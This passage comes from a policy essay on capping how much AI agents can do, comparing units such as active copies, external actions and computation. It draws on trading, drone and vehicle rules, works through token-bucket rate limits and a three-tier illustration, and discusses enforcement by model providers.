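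The argument covers only runs that start from conditions as they would be without the agent. A second run starts from whatever the first one left behind, and if the agent keeps notes, two runs of *T* actions amount to one run of 2*T*. Whether the limit works therefore depends on the person who comes between runs. A rule would have to specify that this is a human, since definitions in the field don't always require one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as "an entity, human or AI" that makes the initial request.

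For agents that work together, Osogami replaces the sequence with a graph that links each action to the ones it builds on, and caps the size of the whole graph. A central controller can keep this count, but without one, agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. The cap wouldn't restrain the insurer either, because its thousand claims agents don't cooperate, so each would get a separate allowance.

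A limit on run length can still reduce volume indirectly, because it means paying reviewers. The insurer's agents take 30 external actions an hour, so with *T* = 30 each copy needs a person to check it once an hour. If a proper check takes five minutes, one reviewer can handle 12 copies, and a thousand copies need 84 reviewers. If the reviewer clicks "approve" after two seconds, the limit has almost no effect.

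### Measured agency

Another proposal would cap a property of the agent itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, by Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, treats agency as separate from intelligence and divides it into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system sticks to its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails. Regulators would set a maximum level, as they do for vehicle emissions, and could set lower ones for sensitive uses.

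To measure the three parts of agency, Boddy and Joseph would look inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers fit to examples until it predicts some trait. Chen and colleagues had earlier used probes to find what a chatbot had inferred about a user's age, gender, education and social status, and then to change it. Boddy and Joseph propose to do the same for agency, with a "slider" from −1 to 1 for each part. One probe measures the current level, and a controller adds or subtracts a pattern of numbers inside the model until the measurement matches the chosen setting.

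This approach is attractive because an agent may find it harder to fake its internal numbers than its behaviour. But Boddy and Joseph present a plan without results, and they acknowledge that it needs testing across different uses and designs. It is unclear whether a score of 0.4 would mean the same thing in different models. A regulator would also need access to the model's internals, and anyone who holds the weights could remove the slider.

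A deeper disagreement concerns where agency comes from. If *Mind The Gap* is right, it comes largely from the loop a model runs in and the permissions it has, so a probe of the model's internals would miss much of it. The same model, with the same score, could have permission to read a calendar in one deployment and to delete a company's database in another.

Like a ceiling on skill, an agency ceiling doesn't limit how many copies run, because the score doesn't depend on the number of copies. Low goal persistence might make each copy give up after fewer attempts, but the insurer could make up the difference by running more copies.

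### Computation

Every copy needs computation, however its designers divide up the work, so a regulator could cap computation instead. Osogami considers inference computation as a measure and rejects it for four reasons. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference computation than with training computation. Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other, which makes it more likely that one copy finds a dangerous loophole. It is hard to say where one run of inference ends, because an agent can store its results for another to reuse. And an agent that keeps learning can absorb a long chain of reasoning into its weights, then later reach the same answer in one step that takes little computation.

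These are good reasons not to treat inference computation as a measure of skill. They matter less for measuring volume, where the question is only how many copies the hardware can run. The fourth still applies to volume, because an agent that needs less computation per action can take more actions under the same limit. The second and third would also be problems for a limit on run length.

Aguirre proposes two hard limits. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any output of an AI model, counting its training, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. When the essay appeared, reaching 10^18 FLOP/s took about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of the newer B200s costing around $5 million. Companies would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach cryptographically signed figures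 to each output. Features built into the chips could help enforce the limits.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describes an accounting method in which the total for an output includes every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. Suppose one of the insurer's agents summarises a claim and a second agent drafts a reply from the summary. The reply's total includes the work of both agents and the training of their models. If an earlier agent prepared the claim file, its work counts too, and the count continues backwards until it reaches something that a person has changed significantly. A small model that learned from a larger model's output also inherits the larger model's training total, so developers can't lower the count by training a small model this way.

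The speed is the computation used for the next output, divided by the time since the last one. This works well for one connected system but poorly for many separate copies. The insurer's thousand agents handle unrelated letters, and one agent's computation can't affect another's reply. Read strictly, the method gives each agent its own speed, so the insurer could run any number of them without approaching the limit. The appendix also offers a shortcut for a single model running steadily, which is to use the speed of the whole cluster of chips, and this would add the copies together. A volume limit needs this second reading, and must also add up all the clusters that one principal owns or rents. The strict reading makes more sense for Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence.

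Splitting the work is a known way around limits on computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that a developer could escape a cap on individual chips by dividing a large training run into smaller ones. This is somewhat difficult for training, because chips that train a large model together need very fast connections. Claims agents need no connection to one another, so their work is easier to split.

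### From computation to copies

The two speeds translate into numbers of copies with a little arithmetic. A model's active parameters are the weights it uses for each token, which in many models are only a fraction of the total. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) explains, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters:

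2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 50 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s per copy

Dividing 10^20 by 10^13 gives ten million copies under the limit. The reporting line of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to 100,000.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one thing and keeps the rest.

| Case | FLOP/s per copy | Copies at 10^20 FLOP/s | Copies at 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
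| 100 billion active parameters, 50 tokens a second | 1 × 10^13 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 10 billion active parameters | 1 × 10^12 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 1 × 10^14 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Writes only a tenth of the time | 1 × 10^12 | 100 million | 1 million |
| Reads ten new tokens for each one it writes | 1.1 × 10^14 | 910,000 | 9,100 |
| Keeps 100,000 tokens in working memory | 2.6 × 10^13 | 3.8 million | 38,000 |

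The row on reading matters because agents often take in long documents and write short replies, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. The last row uses the formula in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, which adds the computation for looking back over earlier text: 4 × layers × width × tokens in memory, where the width is the amount of data each layer handles in this step. With 80 layers and a width of 10,000, both invented but plausible, 100,000 tokens in memory add 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP to each new token, more than the basic computation.

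The calculation also assumes that the chips spend all their time on useful arithmetic, when they often wait for data from memory. If a cluster achieves a tenth of its rated speed, hardware rated at 10^18 FLOP/s runs 10,000 copies instead of 100,000. A rule would have to state whether it limits the chips' rated speed or the speed they achieve.

An estimate using a different method suggests that ten million copies is a very large number. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's reports, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million concurrent agents on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Ten million would be between 6 and 30 percent of the leading-model total. At 30 external actions an hour, ten million copies would take 7.2 billion actions a day. Aguirre's speed limit would therefore do little about fraud or spam,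 though it is meant for superintelligence.

A regulator could lower the limit, but not far enough to hold a principal to ten copies, as in the earlier examples. That would take a limit of 10^14 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the speed of one H100. A limit that low would cover an enormous number of ordinary computers, and a principal could still run a hundred copies of a smaller model under it.

The 10^27 FLOP total hardly affects copies that work separately, but in principle it restrains a collective whose members build on one another's output. If training used 10^26 FLOP, one copy working alone would need nearly three million years to use up the rest. Ten million copies that continually built on one another's output would reach the limit in 104 days, unless a person's changes to that output interrupted the chain. A collective like the one in the Hugging Face intrusion would have to be vastly larger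 than that one for the total to restrain it.

Any limit on computation also loosens with time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for agents, a limit that allows ten million copies of some ability today would allow almost a billion in five years. The decline may be faster now. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, although part of any fall in price can come from cheaper hardware. A count of external actions doesn't have this problem, because the number of scam emails an agent sends doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to write them.

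External actions, counted per recipient, are the best main unit for limiting spam, fraud and other cumulative harm. A cap on active copies is a sensible addition where agents might share discoveries, because most of that sharing can happen before they take any external action. Computation is better suited to a trigger threshold than a cap, because regulators can use it to identify which operators are large enough to need a closer look.

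| Unit | Measurability | Link to harm | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active copies | Fair for whoever runs the servers, poor for outsiders | Moderate; misses pace and permissions | Easy: give each copy more work or run it faster |
| External actions, per recipient | Good where the other party keeps records | Strong for cumulative harm, weaker for spying and large single payments | Moderate: use ordinary software, public posts or other people's accounts |
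| Length of run | Good for steps if the operator is honest | Indirect; depends on what the human check achieves | Easy: restart with notes, or approve without looking |
| Measured agency | Unproven; needs access to the model's internals | Unclear; the same for one copy or a million | Easy for anyone who holds the weights |
| Computation per second | Good for large clusters, poor for small machines | Weak; sets only a loose upper bound on copies | Moderate: use smaller models or spread work across sites |

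## Setting the number: lessons from trading, drones and driverless cars

A regulator that has decided what to count still has to pick a number. Nobody has much experience doing this for AI agents, but other regulators have done it for trading software, drones and unusual cars. Their numbers range from one drone to 20,000 orders a day. Going over a threshold may mean filling in a form, or it may be forbidden outright.

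### Why exchanges limit speed

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital began using new trading software, but its staff had left old code running on one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the system sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Four million orders in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second. With a limit of 10 a second, the same fault would have produced 27,000 orders and, if the loss had shrunk in proportion, cost about $3 million. That limit suits a private investor, but a broker of Knight's size couldn't have done business under it, which is why most of the rules below have more than one level.

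### India's 10 orders a second

SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, requires private investors who write their own trading programs to register them with the exchange only if the programs send more than a set number of orders per second through a broker's programming interface. SEBI left the number to a forum of brokers, working with the exchanges and in consultation with the regulator. The resulting limit is 10 orders per second, and HDFC Securities' *Safer Participation in Algorithmic Trading* tells customers they can automate orders up to that rate without registering.

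The number is a trigger threshold, since faster trading is legal after registration. *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025), by the Indian broker Zerodha, gives the likely reasoning. Most private investors automate their trades for convenience and don't compete on speed, so even a low threshold wouldn't affect them. Zerodha already limited its customers to 10 orders a second and wrongly guessed that the official number would be higher.

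A slow trader still has some duties:

- Orders carry a tag. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the National Stock Exchange, every order a client sends through the interface counts as algorithmic and needs one, even below the threshold. An exchange can use the tag of a registered program to halt that program's orders and no others.
- Investors who run their own code must connect from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved. Zerodha explains that this is meant to stop unlicensed money managers from trading for many people with shared passwords.
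- Programs may not place market orders, which buy or sell at whatever price is available. A program has to name a price, which limits how much a single bad order can cost.

So below the threshold, the Indian rule requires tracing but not approval. The same division makes sense for agents, because tagging an action takes little work once the software exists, and a regulator can't add up one principal's actions without a way to tell whose they are.

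The threshold doesn't apply to programs that companies sell to investors, which SEBI requires to be registered at any speed. One seller who commented on Zerodha's page claimed more than 500 active clients. If each sent 10 orders a second, the software would send more than 5,000 a second without any account exceeding the threshold. Copies of one AI agent working for many customers raise the same problem.

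A per-second threshold also allows a great deal of trading. The Indian stock market is open for 6.25 hours a day, so a program that never exceeds 10 orders a second can send:

10 × 3,600 × 6.25 = 225,000 orders a day

An investor could do this every day without registering. The threshold limits how much a faulty program can do in the minute before its owner notices, but it barely limits the daily total. For an agent that sends scam messages, the daily total would matter more.

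### Delays and complaints

The Indian rule took longer to introduce than SEBI planned. The brokers' forum was supposed to finish its standards by 1 April 2025, but SEBI extended the deadline to 1 May, according to RegAlert's *Extension of timeline for formulation of implementation standards pertaining to SEBI Circular* (2025). The rule was due to start on 1 August, but the exchanges published their detailed instructions only ten days before. SEBI postponed the start to 1 October after brokers and software sellers objected.

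The exchanges then revised the instructions in the second half of September. SEBI (2025) said at the end of the month that most brokers needed more time to change their systems. Brokers who were ready would start on 1 October, and the rest had until 1 April 2026, with interim deadlines for registering products and joining a test session. A broker who missed the interim deadlines could not take on new clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026.

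The circular therefore took almost 14 months to apply in full, in an industry where every trader already has an account with a licensed broker. A rule for AI agents would have to start without such accounts.

In *SEBI's latest algo trading rules*, a mid-2025 discussion on a traders' forum, one participant called the limit of 10 orders a second too low and listed brokers that allowed 20, 25 or 50. The same trader worried that the limit would take effect before anyone could register. The second complaint is more serious, because a threshold meant to trigger registration becomes a ban in practice if nobody is ready to process applications.

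The fixed address requirement also caused trouble. One reader of Zerodha's page wanted to trade from a phone on both home and office networks, which have different addresses. Another asked whether two friends in a shared office could share an address. These problems are small, but they show that the tracing rules can bother ordinary users more than the numerical limit does.

### Daily lines and ratios

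China's stock exchanges treat an account as high-frequency if it places and cancels at least 300 orders in one second or at least 20,000 in one day. These are also trigger thresholds, so an account that reaches either one faces extra reporting and closer monitoring, and may be charged higher fees.

China's per-second threshold is 30 times as high as India's, but its daily threshold is much stricter than anything in the Indian rule. A program that sends 10 orders a second reaches China's daily threshold of 20,000 in about 33 minutes, which makes its owner a high-frequency trader there. In India, the owner could run the same program all day without registering. A program that sends 300 orders a second crosses the Chinese daily threshold after 67 seconds.

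The two countries' thresholds catch different conduct, sudden bursts of activity for the per-second threshold and sustained activity for the daily one, so neither is simply stricter. Using both leaves traders less room to adapt, since a trader who slows down to get under the per-second threshold still has to stay under the daily one.

The European Union adds a different kind of measure. It does use message rates as one sign of high-frequency trading, with averages of two messages a second in a single security or four across a trading venue. But under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, venues must also limit the ratio of orders to completed trades. A technical standard from 2017 sets out the calculation, which venues make for each member and each security:

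ratio = (number of orders ÷ number of trades) − 1

A trader who sends 10,000 orders and completes 400 trades has a ratio of 24. Each venue chooses its own maximum. (There is a second version of the formula that uses the volume of orders instead of their number.)

This ratio measures waste. Orders that never lead to a trade still take up the venue's capacity, and large numbers of them can mislead other traders. But it doesn't limit volume, because a trader with a million orders and 40,000 trades also scores 24.

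A similar ratio could be useful for agents. Someone guessing passwords has many failed logins for each one that works, and a spammer sends many messages for each reply. Most of the intruders' actions at Hugging Face failed, so their ratio would have stood out. The insurer's claims agents would have a low ratio because they write to people who are expecting a letter. But a dishonest principal can fake successes, for example by setting up accounts that reply to its own messages, so the ratio is better for flagging suspicious activity than for setting a limit.

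### One hundred drones

The closest precedent for using a number in place of certification comes from American aviation. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight (FAA, 2025). Companies currently need a waiver or exemption, granted case by case, for such flights.

Part 108 would let an operator with a small fleet fly under a permit. Larger fleets, heavier drones and flights over more crowded areas would require a certificate. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* ("beyond visual line of sight") lists fleet size among the factors that make an operation riskier, along with the weight, size and speed of the aircraft. The agency could issue permits promptly because the operations would be limited. Before granting a certificate, it would review the operation thoroughly, and the operator would need a training program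 and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

The numbers depend on what the drones do. The table is based on a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025).

| Use | Most active drones under a permit | Route to a larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | Certificate |
| Demonstration | 50 | None |
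| Aerial surveying | 25 | Certificate |
| Civic interest (work for public bodies) | 25 | Certificate |
| Agriculture | 10 | Certificate |
| Training | 10 | None |
| Recreation | 1 | None |
| Flight testing | No limit | Not needed |

Other readers of the proposal disagree on two entries. The law firm Pillsbury and the surveying company Woolpert both give 25 for agriculture. Woolpert's *Part 108* (2025) also says the limit of 25 surveying drones still applies under a certificate. If that is right, the number for surveying is a cap, and the certificate would only allow heavier drones and busier areas.

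Whether an operator can exceed the limit, shown in the last column, matters as much as the number. Under the FAA's proposal, 100 drones is a trigger threshold for package delivery, so a company that wants 101 can apply for a certificate. For recreation, the limit of 1 is a prohibition on having more, because the FAA would not issue certificates for that use. A rule on agents could reasonably include both kinds of limit. For example, a regulator might allow very large volumes of customer service under a certificate but offer no way to get approval for large volumes of unsolicited calls to strangers.

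The number doesn't replace every check. Under a permit, a delivery drone may weigh no more than 55 pounds and fly only over areas of up to moderate population density, which Supply Chain Dive says include suburbs. Manufacturers must also declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted technical standards. A small operator does avoid the detailed review of its organisation.

### Why a limit for each operator makes sense

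Crash risk alone doesn't seem to explain why the FAA would limit each operator's fleet. Two companies with 100 drones each are about as dangerous to the people below as one company with 200. If the FAA only wanted fewer crashes, it would focus on the total number of drones in the sky, whoever owned them.

A per-operator limit makes more sense if the danger grows faster than the fleet. This could happen because one organisation has trouble supervising so many aircraft, or because a single mistake, such as a bad software update, affects them all at once. The duties that come with a certificate fit this explanation, since they mostly concern how the company manages itself. Similarly, if the insurer gives its agents a faulty instruction, all thousand copies follow it, whereas a thousand separate companies would rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

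For cumulative harm such as spam, the total across all principals matters more, and a limit on each principal is only a practical way to reduce that total.

Counting drones works better than counting copies of an agent because a drone has a natural top speed. Part 108 would limit drones to 87 knots, and a drone can't deliver two parcels at opposite ends of a city at once. If each delivery takes half an hour and the drones fly 12 hours a day, 100 drones can make at most 2,400 deliveries a day. Copies of an agent have no fixed top speed, so a cap on copies borrowed from the drone rule would also need a limit on actions.

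### What critics say about the drone numbers

Small drone companies dislike the sudden change at the threshold. Zoldi reports in *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff?* that experts at an industry meeting called it a "regulatory cliff" because adding one drone could give an operator very different duties. Some feared that companies would stop growing to avoid it. One participant said an existing FAA certification had taken 16 months, which counted as fast. Others asked what a small firm should do if a new contract doubled its fleet overnight.

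Agents make this problem worse. The insurer went from one copy to a thousand in three hours, and no agency will review an application that quickly. Either companies have to apply well before they grow, or the rule needs an intermediate level that lets them keep working at a moderate volume while they wait.

The same critics argue that fleet size is a poor measure of risk. A company with 101 drones over farmland may need a certificate when one with 50 over a town does not, even though the first may be safer. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a related criticism of another part of the proposal. The FAA would use population density to help decide which drones must be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Density helps predict how many people a falling drone might hit, but it's a poor guide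 to the risk of colliding with a plane, because some empty areas have a lot of low-flying aircraft. The rule would therefore be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

The lesson for agents is to avoid using one number for harms as different as spam and the sharing of discoveries.

Companies also argued about how to define the unit. The proposal counts "active aircraft", meaning those in use and listed on the operator's permit application. *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter* (Crenshaw, 2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the FAA to let operators keep a larger pool of registered drones so they could swap one out for repairs without telling the agency each time. Listing individual copies would be unworkable for agents, which may start and finish within seconds, so the operator could report only the highest number running at once.

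Some public safety agencies would lose freedom they already have, because their current nationwide waivers have no fleet limit, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*. A limit on agents would meet the same resistance from nearly everyone, because almost no user is under one today.

The final numbers are still unknown. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline for publishing it is 7 December. When the FAA reopened public comments in January 2026, it asked about right of way and equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, but not about fleet sizes. This is weak evidence that the fleet numbers will survive.

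### Cars that don't meet the standards

American road safety law has an older limit of this kind. Carmakers must normally certify that every car meets federal safety standards, some of which are written for cars with a human driver who needs mirrors and pedals. A maker can ask the government for a temporary exemption, which on most grounds allows it to sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months. In 2020 the company Nuro received an exemption for up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles with no room for a driver over two years.

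To get the exemption, a maker has to keep the numbers low and also argue that the vehicle is safe enough. The exact safety test depends on the grounds for the exemption. The cap on numbers limits the damage if the safety argument turns out to be wrong. A volume limit could play the same modest but useful role for AI agents. A regulator who is fairly sure that an agent is safe could let it run in small numbers first.

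The limit applies to annual sales, so the number of exempt vehicles on the road can keep growing if the government renews the exemption. After four years at the maximum, there could be 10,000. A rule that let a company start 2,500 new agents a year would also let the total grow, unless the old ones shut down. The vehicle limit also covers only vehicles that fail to meet the standards. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet them, and its maker can then sell any number.

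Congress wrote the 2,500 figure into law, which makes it hard to change. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it, and later bills have proposed similar increases. SEBI avoided this problem by requiring a threshold in its circular and leaving the figure to others. AI agents are changing fast, so a legislature would do better to write the purpose of the limit into law and let an agency revise the number. The danger is that the industry will then lobby the agency, though in India, at least, letting brokers help choose the number didn't produce a generous one.

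### Prohibition or threshold, and over what period

These rules differ mainly in what happens at the line and in how long the counting period is.

A trigger threshold suits activities that are acceptable at high volume if the operator takes more care. It lets the insurer keep its thousand agents, but it requires an agency with enough staff to process applications. A prohibition is simpler to run and suits activities where no amount of care would make a high volume acceptable. Both give principals a reason to stay just below the limit, or to split into several companies that each stay below it.

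The counting period determines which harm the limit affects, as the Indian and Chinese rules show. Having only a long-period limit is risky because agents can use up the whole allowance at once. The insurer's thousand copies could do so in two minutes.

Fixed periods also let an agent take twice its limit within minutes. If the limit is 1,000 actions per calendar day, an agent can take 1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another 1,000 at 12:01 a.m. Counting actions over any 24 hours, instead of from midnight to midnight, prevents this.

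A strict limit over a short period causes the opposite problem, because legitimate work often comes in bursts. Someone who asks an agent to send 80 wedding invitations wants them to go out together, and may then need nothing for a week. A limit of one action per second would spread the invitations over 80 seconds, which is harmless, but at one per minute they would take 80 minutes.

### The token bucket

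Engineers have a standard method that allows bursts and still limits the total. It is called a token bucket, and AI companies already use it to limit customers' requests. (These tokens have nothing to do with the word fragments that language models read.)

A token bucket holds up to *b* tokens. New tokens arrive at a steady rate of *r* per second, and any that don't fit are lost. Each action uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait for the next token.

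The maximum number of actions follows directly. At the start of any period, the bucket contains at most *b* tokens. During the next *t* seconds, at most *rt* more arrive. Since every action costs one token:

actions in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

An agent with a bucket of 100 tokens and a refill rate of one per second can take at most 100 + 1 × 3,600 = 3,700 actions in an hour. A plain limit of one per second would allow 3,600. The bucket adds less than 3 percent to the hourly total, but it lets the agent send all 80 invitations at once. If the agent empties the bucket and then stops, the bucket refills in 100 seconds.

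Over a whole day, the same bucket allows 100 + 86,400 = 86,500 actions, almost all of them from the refill rather than the initial burst. A regulator who also cares about the daily total can add a separate daily limit, as the Chinese exchanges do.

The formula also helps with choosing the numbers. Suppose an agent goes wrong and its operator needs time *T* to notice and stop it. The most it can do in the meantime is *b* + *rT*. If the regulator decides that no more than *D* bad actions are tolerable, the highest acceptable refill rate is:

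*r* = (*D* − *b*) ÷ *T*

Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *b* is 100. An operator who needs three hours (10,800 seconds) to stop everything can have a refill rate of (1,000 − 100) ÷ 10,800, or one action every 12 seconds. An operator who needs only 15 minutes (900 seconds) is twelve times as fast and can have a rate twelve times as high, or one action per second.

None of the trading, drone or vehicle rules ties its number to the operator's response time, but doing so seems fair for agents, because it rewards companies for responding quickly, which is what limits the harm from speed. The regulator would have to test the response time, preferably without warning and at night, because a company's own estimate is likely to be optimistic. Choosing *D* remains a matter of judgment, since a thousand mistaken payments could ruin people but a thousand mistaken reminders are only a nuisance.

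### An illustration with three tiers

The following rule illustrates how the pieces could fit together. Its numbers are invented, and no government has proposed it. It counts external actions per recipient and adds up everything that one principal's agents do. The last column shows terms a regulator and the insurer might agree on.

| | No paperwork | Registration | Certificate for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
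| External actions in any 24 hours | 1,000 | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| Bucket size | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Refill rate | 1 a minute | 1 a second | 10 a second |
| Most copies active at once | 10 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Time to stop every copy | 8 hours (assumed) | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Most actions before the stop | 580 | 2,800 | 8,000 |

The lowest tier is for households and very small businesses. A clerk in the earlier example takes 240 external actions a day, so 1,000 a day is the work of about four clerks. The refill rate is set low on the assumption that nobody is watching and the owner may be asleep. If the agent goes wrong at midnight, it can take at most 100 + 480 = 580 actions by eight in the morning. As in India, the actions would still carry a tag.

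An operator that wants to exceed any of the first four numbers has to register, name a responsible person, keep records and show that it can stop all its agents within half an hour. Registration should be quick and almost automatic, like the drone permit.

Above the second tier, the operator needs a certificate, and the regulator sets the numbers case by case. The insurer's thousand copies take 720,000 external actions a day, or about 8.3 a second, so a refill rate of 10 leaves room for a busy week after a storm. In return, the insurer must be able to stop everything in five minutes and show that it can correct or pay for up to 8,000 bad actions. It may not exceed the numbers in its certificate without a new review.

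The middle tier also eases the sudden jump in requirements that worries drone companies. While the insurer waits for its certificate, it can register and run 69 claims agents, each of which takes 720 external actions a day if it works around the clock.

The limit on copies is meant for agents that share discoveries. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a crucial discovery, as in the invented odds used earlier, the chance that at least one makes it is 0.1 percent with ten copies, about 5 percent with 500 and about 14 percent with 1,500. That is a reason to look more closely at what the largest operators let their agents share with each other.

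Payments would still need their own limit on value, and a fraudster could still do considerable harm within the lowest tier. If one scam message in a thousand succeeds, someone who stays within that tier still finds one victim a day. With 240 false identities, the same person could send 240,000 messages a day and never have to register.

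## Choosing who enforces the limit

Someone has to count the actions, refuse those over the limit and notice when 240 identities belong to one person. The operator could keep the count, but the limit is there to restrain the operator. Three other kinds of organization are better placed. A model provider runs the model and returns its output. A cloud provider rents out machines. A receiving service, such as a mail service, a bank or a government office, receives the agent's external actions. One company can have several of these roles, and Google has all three.

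### Model providers

Whenever an agent needs the model to choose its next step, its software sends a request to the model provider and waits for the output. The provider sees the account, the time, the number of tokens and, at least briefly, the text. It can refuse a request, slow down an account or close the account.

It may also see a whole sequence of steps, and some harms appear only in the sequence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step looks innocent, but together they may leak confidential data, which the mail service can't detect because it sees only the email.

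However, the customer's software usually carries out the external action, so the provider can't be sure whether an email went out or how many people it reached. It also can't tell whether the same customer runs more agents on a competitor's model.

In the September 2026 study that also compared training thresholds, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined what providers can already do by rating twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. Some monitor use, for example by counting tokens. Others verify claims, such as which model made a tool call, or restrict use through filters, off-switches and rate limits. Ansari started with 27 candidates and kept those that had an academic source, some evidence from vendors and a function that no other candidate covered.

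Each mechanism has a readiness rating:

- 1, currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product.
- 2, near-term: the technology exists, but companies need roughly two to three years to integrate it or scale it up.
- 3, requires research: key parts are missing, and supplying them may take five to ten years.
- 4, speculative: only an academic concept exists.

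When two ratings seemed possible, Ansari chose the more cautious one. The evidence comes from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May 2026.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms earned the top rating. Rate limiting is one of them, and all four companies use it and publish figures. At Anthropic, the limits ran from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier of customers to 4,000 in the highest standard tier. (Anthropic now has three tiers, called Start, Build and Scale, instead of four, so the numbers may have changed.)

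### Whom a request limit stops

A top rating means that the technology is on the market, not that it stops anyone. To judge its effect, Ansari considered twelve types of adversary, combining four roles with three levels of resources. A developer trains the model, a deployer serves it or builds it into a product, a user sends it requests, and a fine-tuner retrains an existing model. The highest level of resources is that of a state. These are the ratings for rate limiting:

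| Role | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| User | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Of the twelve adversaries, rate limiting is adequate against two and partly adequate against four. It doesn't apply to the other six, because developers and fine-tuners do their work before anyone sends the model a request.

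It looks generous to give rate limiting no "inadequate" ratings. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer, mostly because it can run models on its own machines, where a provider's filters and off-switches don't apply. Rate limiting gets "partial" on the grounds that the deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. But a state with enough machines of its own may not need the platform, and then a request limit would fail for the same reason as the filters.

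A limit on each principal also depends on knowing who the principal is. Ansari rates account identity and request tracing as adequate against users and deployers with low resources, partial against those with medium resources, and inadequate against those with high resources. Such a limit can't work better than the identity check it relies on, so it would probably be inadequate against those with high resources too.

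The study relies largely on one person's judgment. An engineer who hadn't seen Ansari's ratings rated the readiness of seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five, including rate limiting. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With so few ratings, changing one would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

Nobody rechecked the adversary ratings, and a few look odd. For example, Ansari rates token counting inadequate against a deployer with low resources but partial against one with medium resources. Ansari also searched the vendors' documents by keyword rather than reading them in full. The finding that rate limits are in use is therefore much better supported than the findings about which adversaries they stop.

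### Why a billing limit is not yet a safety limit

Providers use request limits mainly to share out capacity and manage billing, but also partly for safety. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new customers may start below the standard limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and their limits rise as they build up a history. This is sensible because a fraudster whose accounts keep getting closed may never get past the lowest limits.

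But these limits count requests, not external actions. Suppose each of the insurer's external actions takes eight requests. Its thousand agents take 500 external actions a minute, so they would need 4,000 requests a minute, which is the highest standard limit Ansari found at Anthropic. At the same ratio, a customer on the lowest limit could take 9,000 external actions a day. A fraudster who uses an ordinary program to send the model's text could take far more.

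Even requests are hard to compare. Ansari found that Anthropic let customers submit up to 100,000 requests in a single batch, under separate limits. For agents that Anthropic hosts, it had another limit of 300 creation requests a minute. If each creation request starts one agent, the insurer could start its thousand agents in under four minutes.

The limits also apply to accounts, not people. OpenAI applies them to organisations and projects, and says they are "not individual user allowances". Anthropic sets them for each organisation, but when customers buy its models through the Claude Platform on Amazon's cloud, the starting limits apply to each workspace, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. None of these limits covers a person's use of other providers.

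Finally, the limits loosen as customers grow. OpenAI automatically moves an organisation to a higher tier when its total purchases reach a set amount. Anthropic lets customers request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. Raising limits for growing customers makes commercial sense, but it is the opposite of how a trigger threshold works.

To turn request limits into a safety measure, a regulator would have to require providers to verify their customers, add up usage across each principal's accounts, report large totals in a common format, and be able to stop all of a principal's agents at once. Providers would still be poor at counting external actions, but they are better placed to enforce a cap on active copies because those run on their servers.

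### Cloud providers

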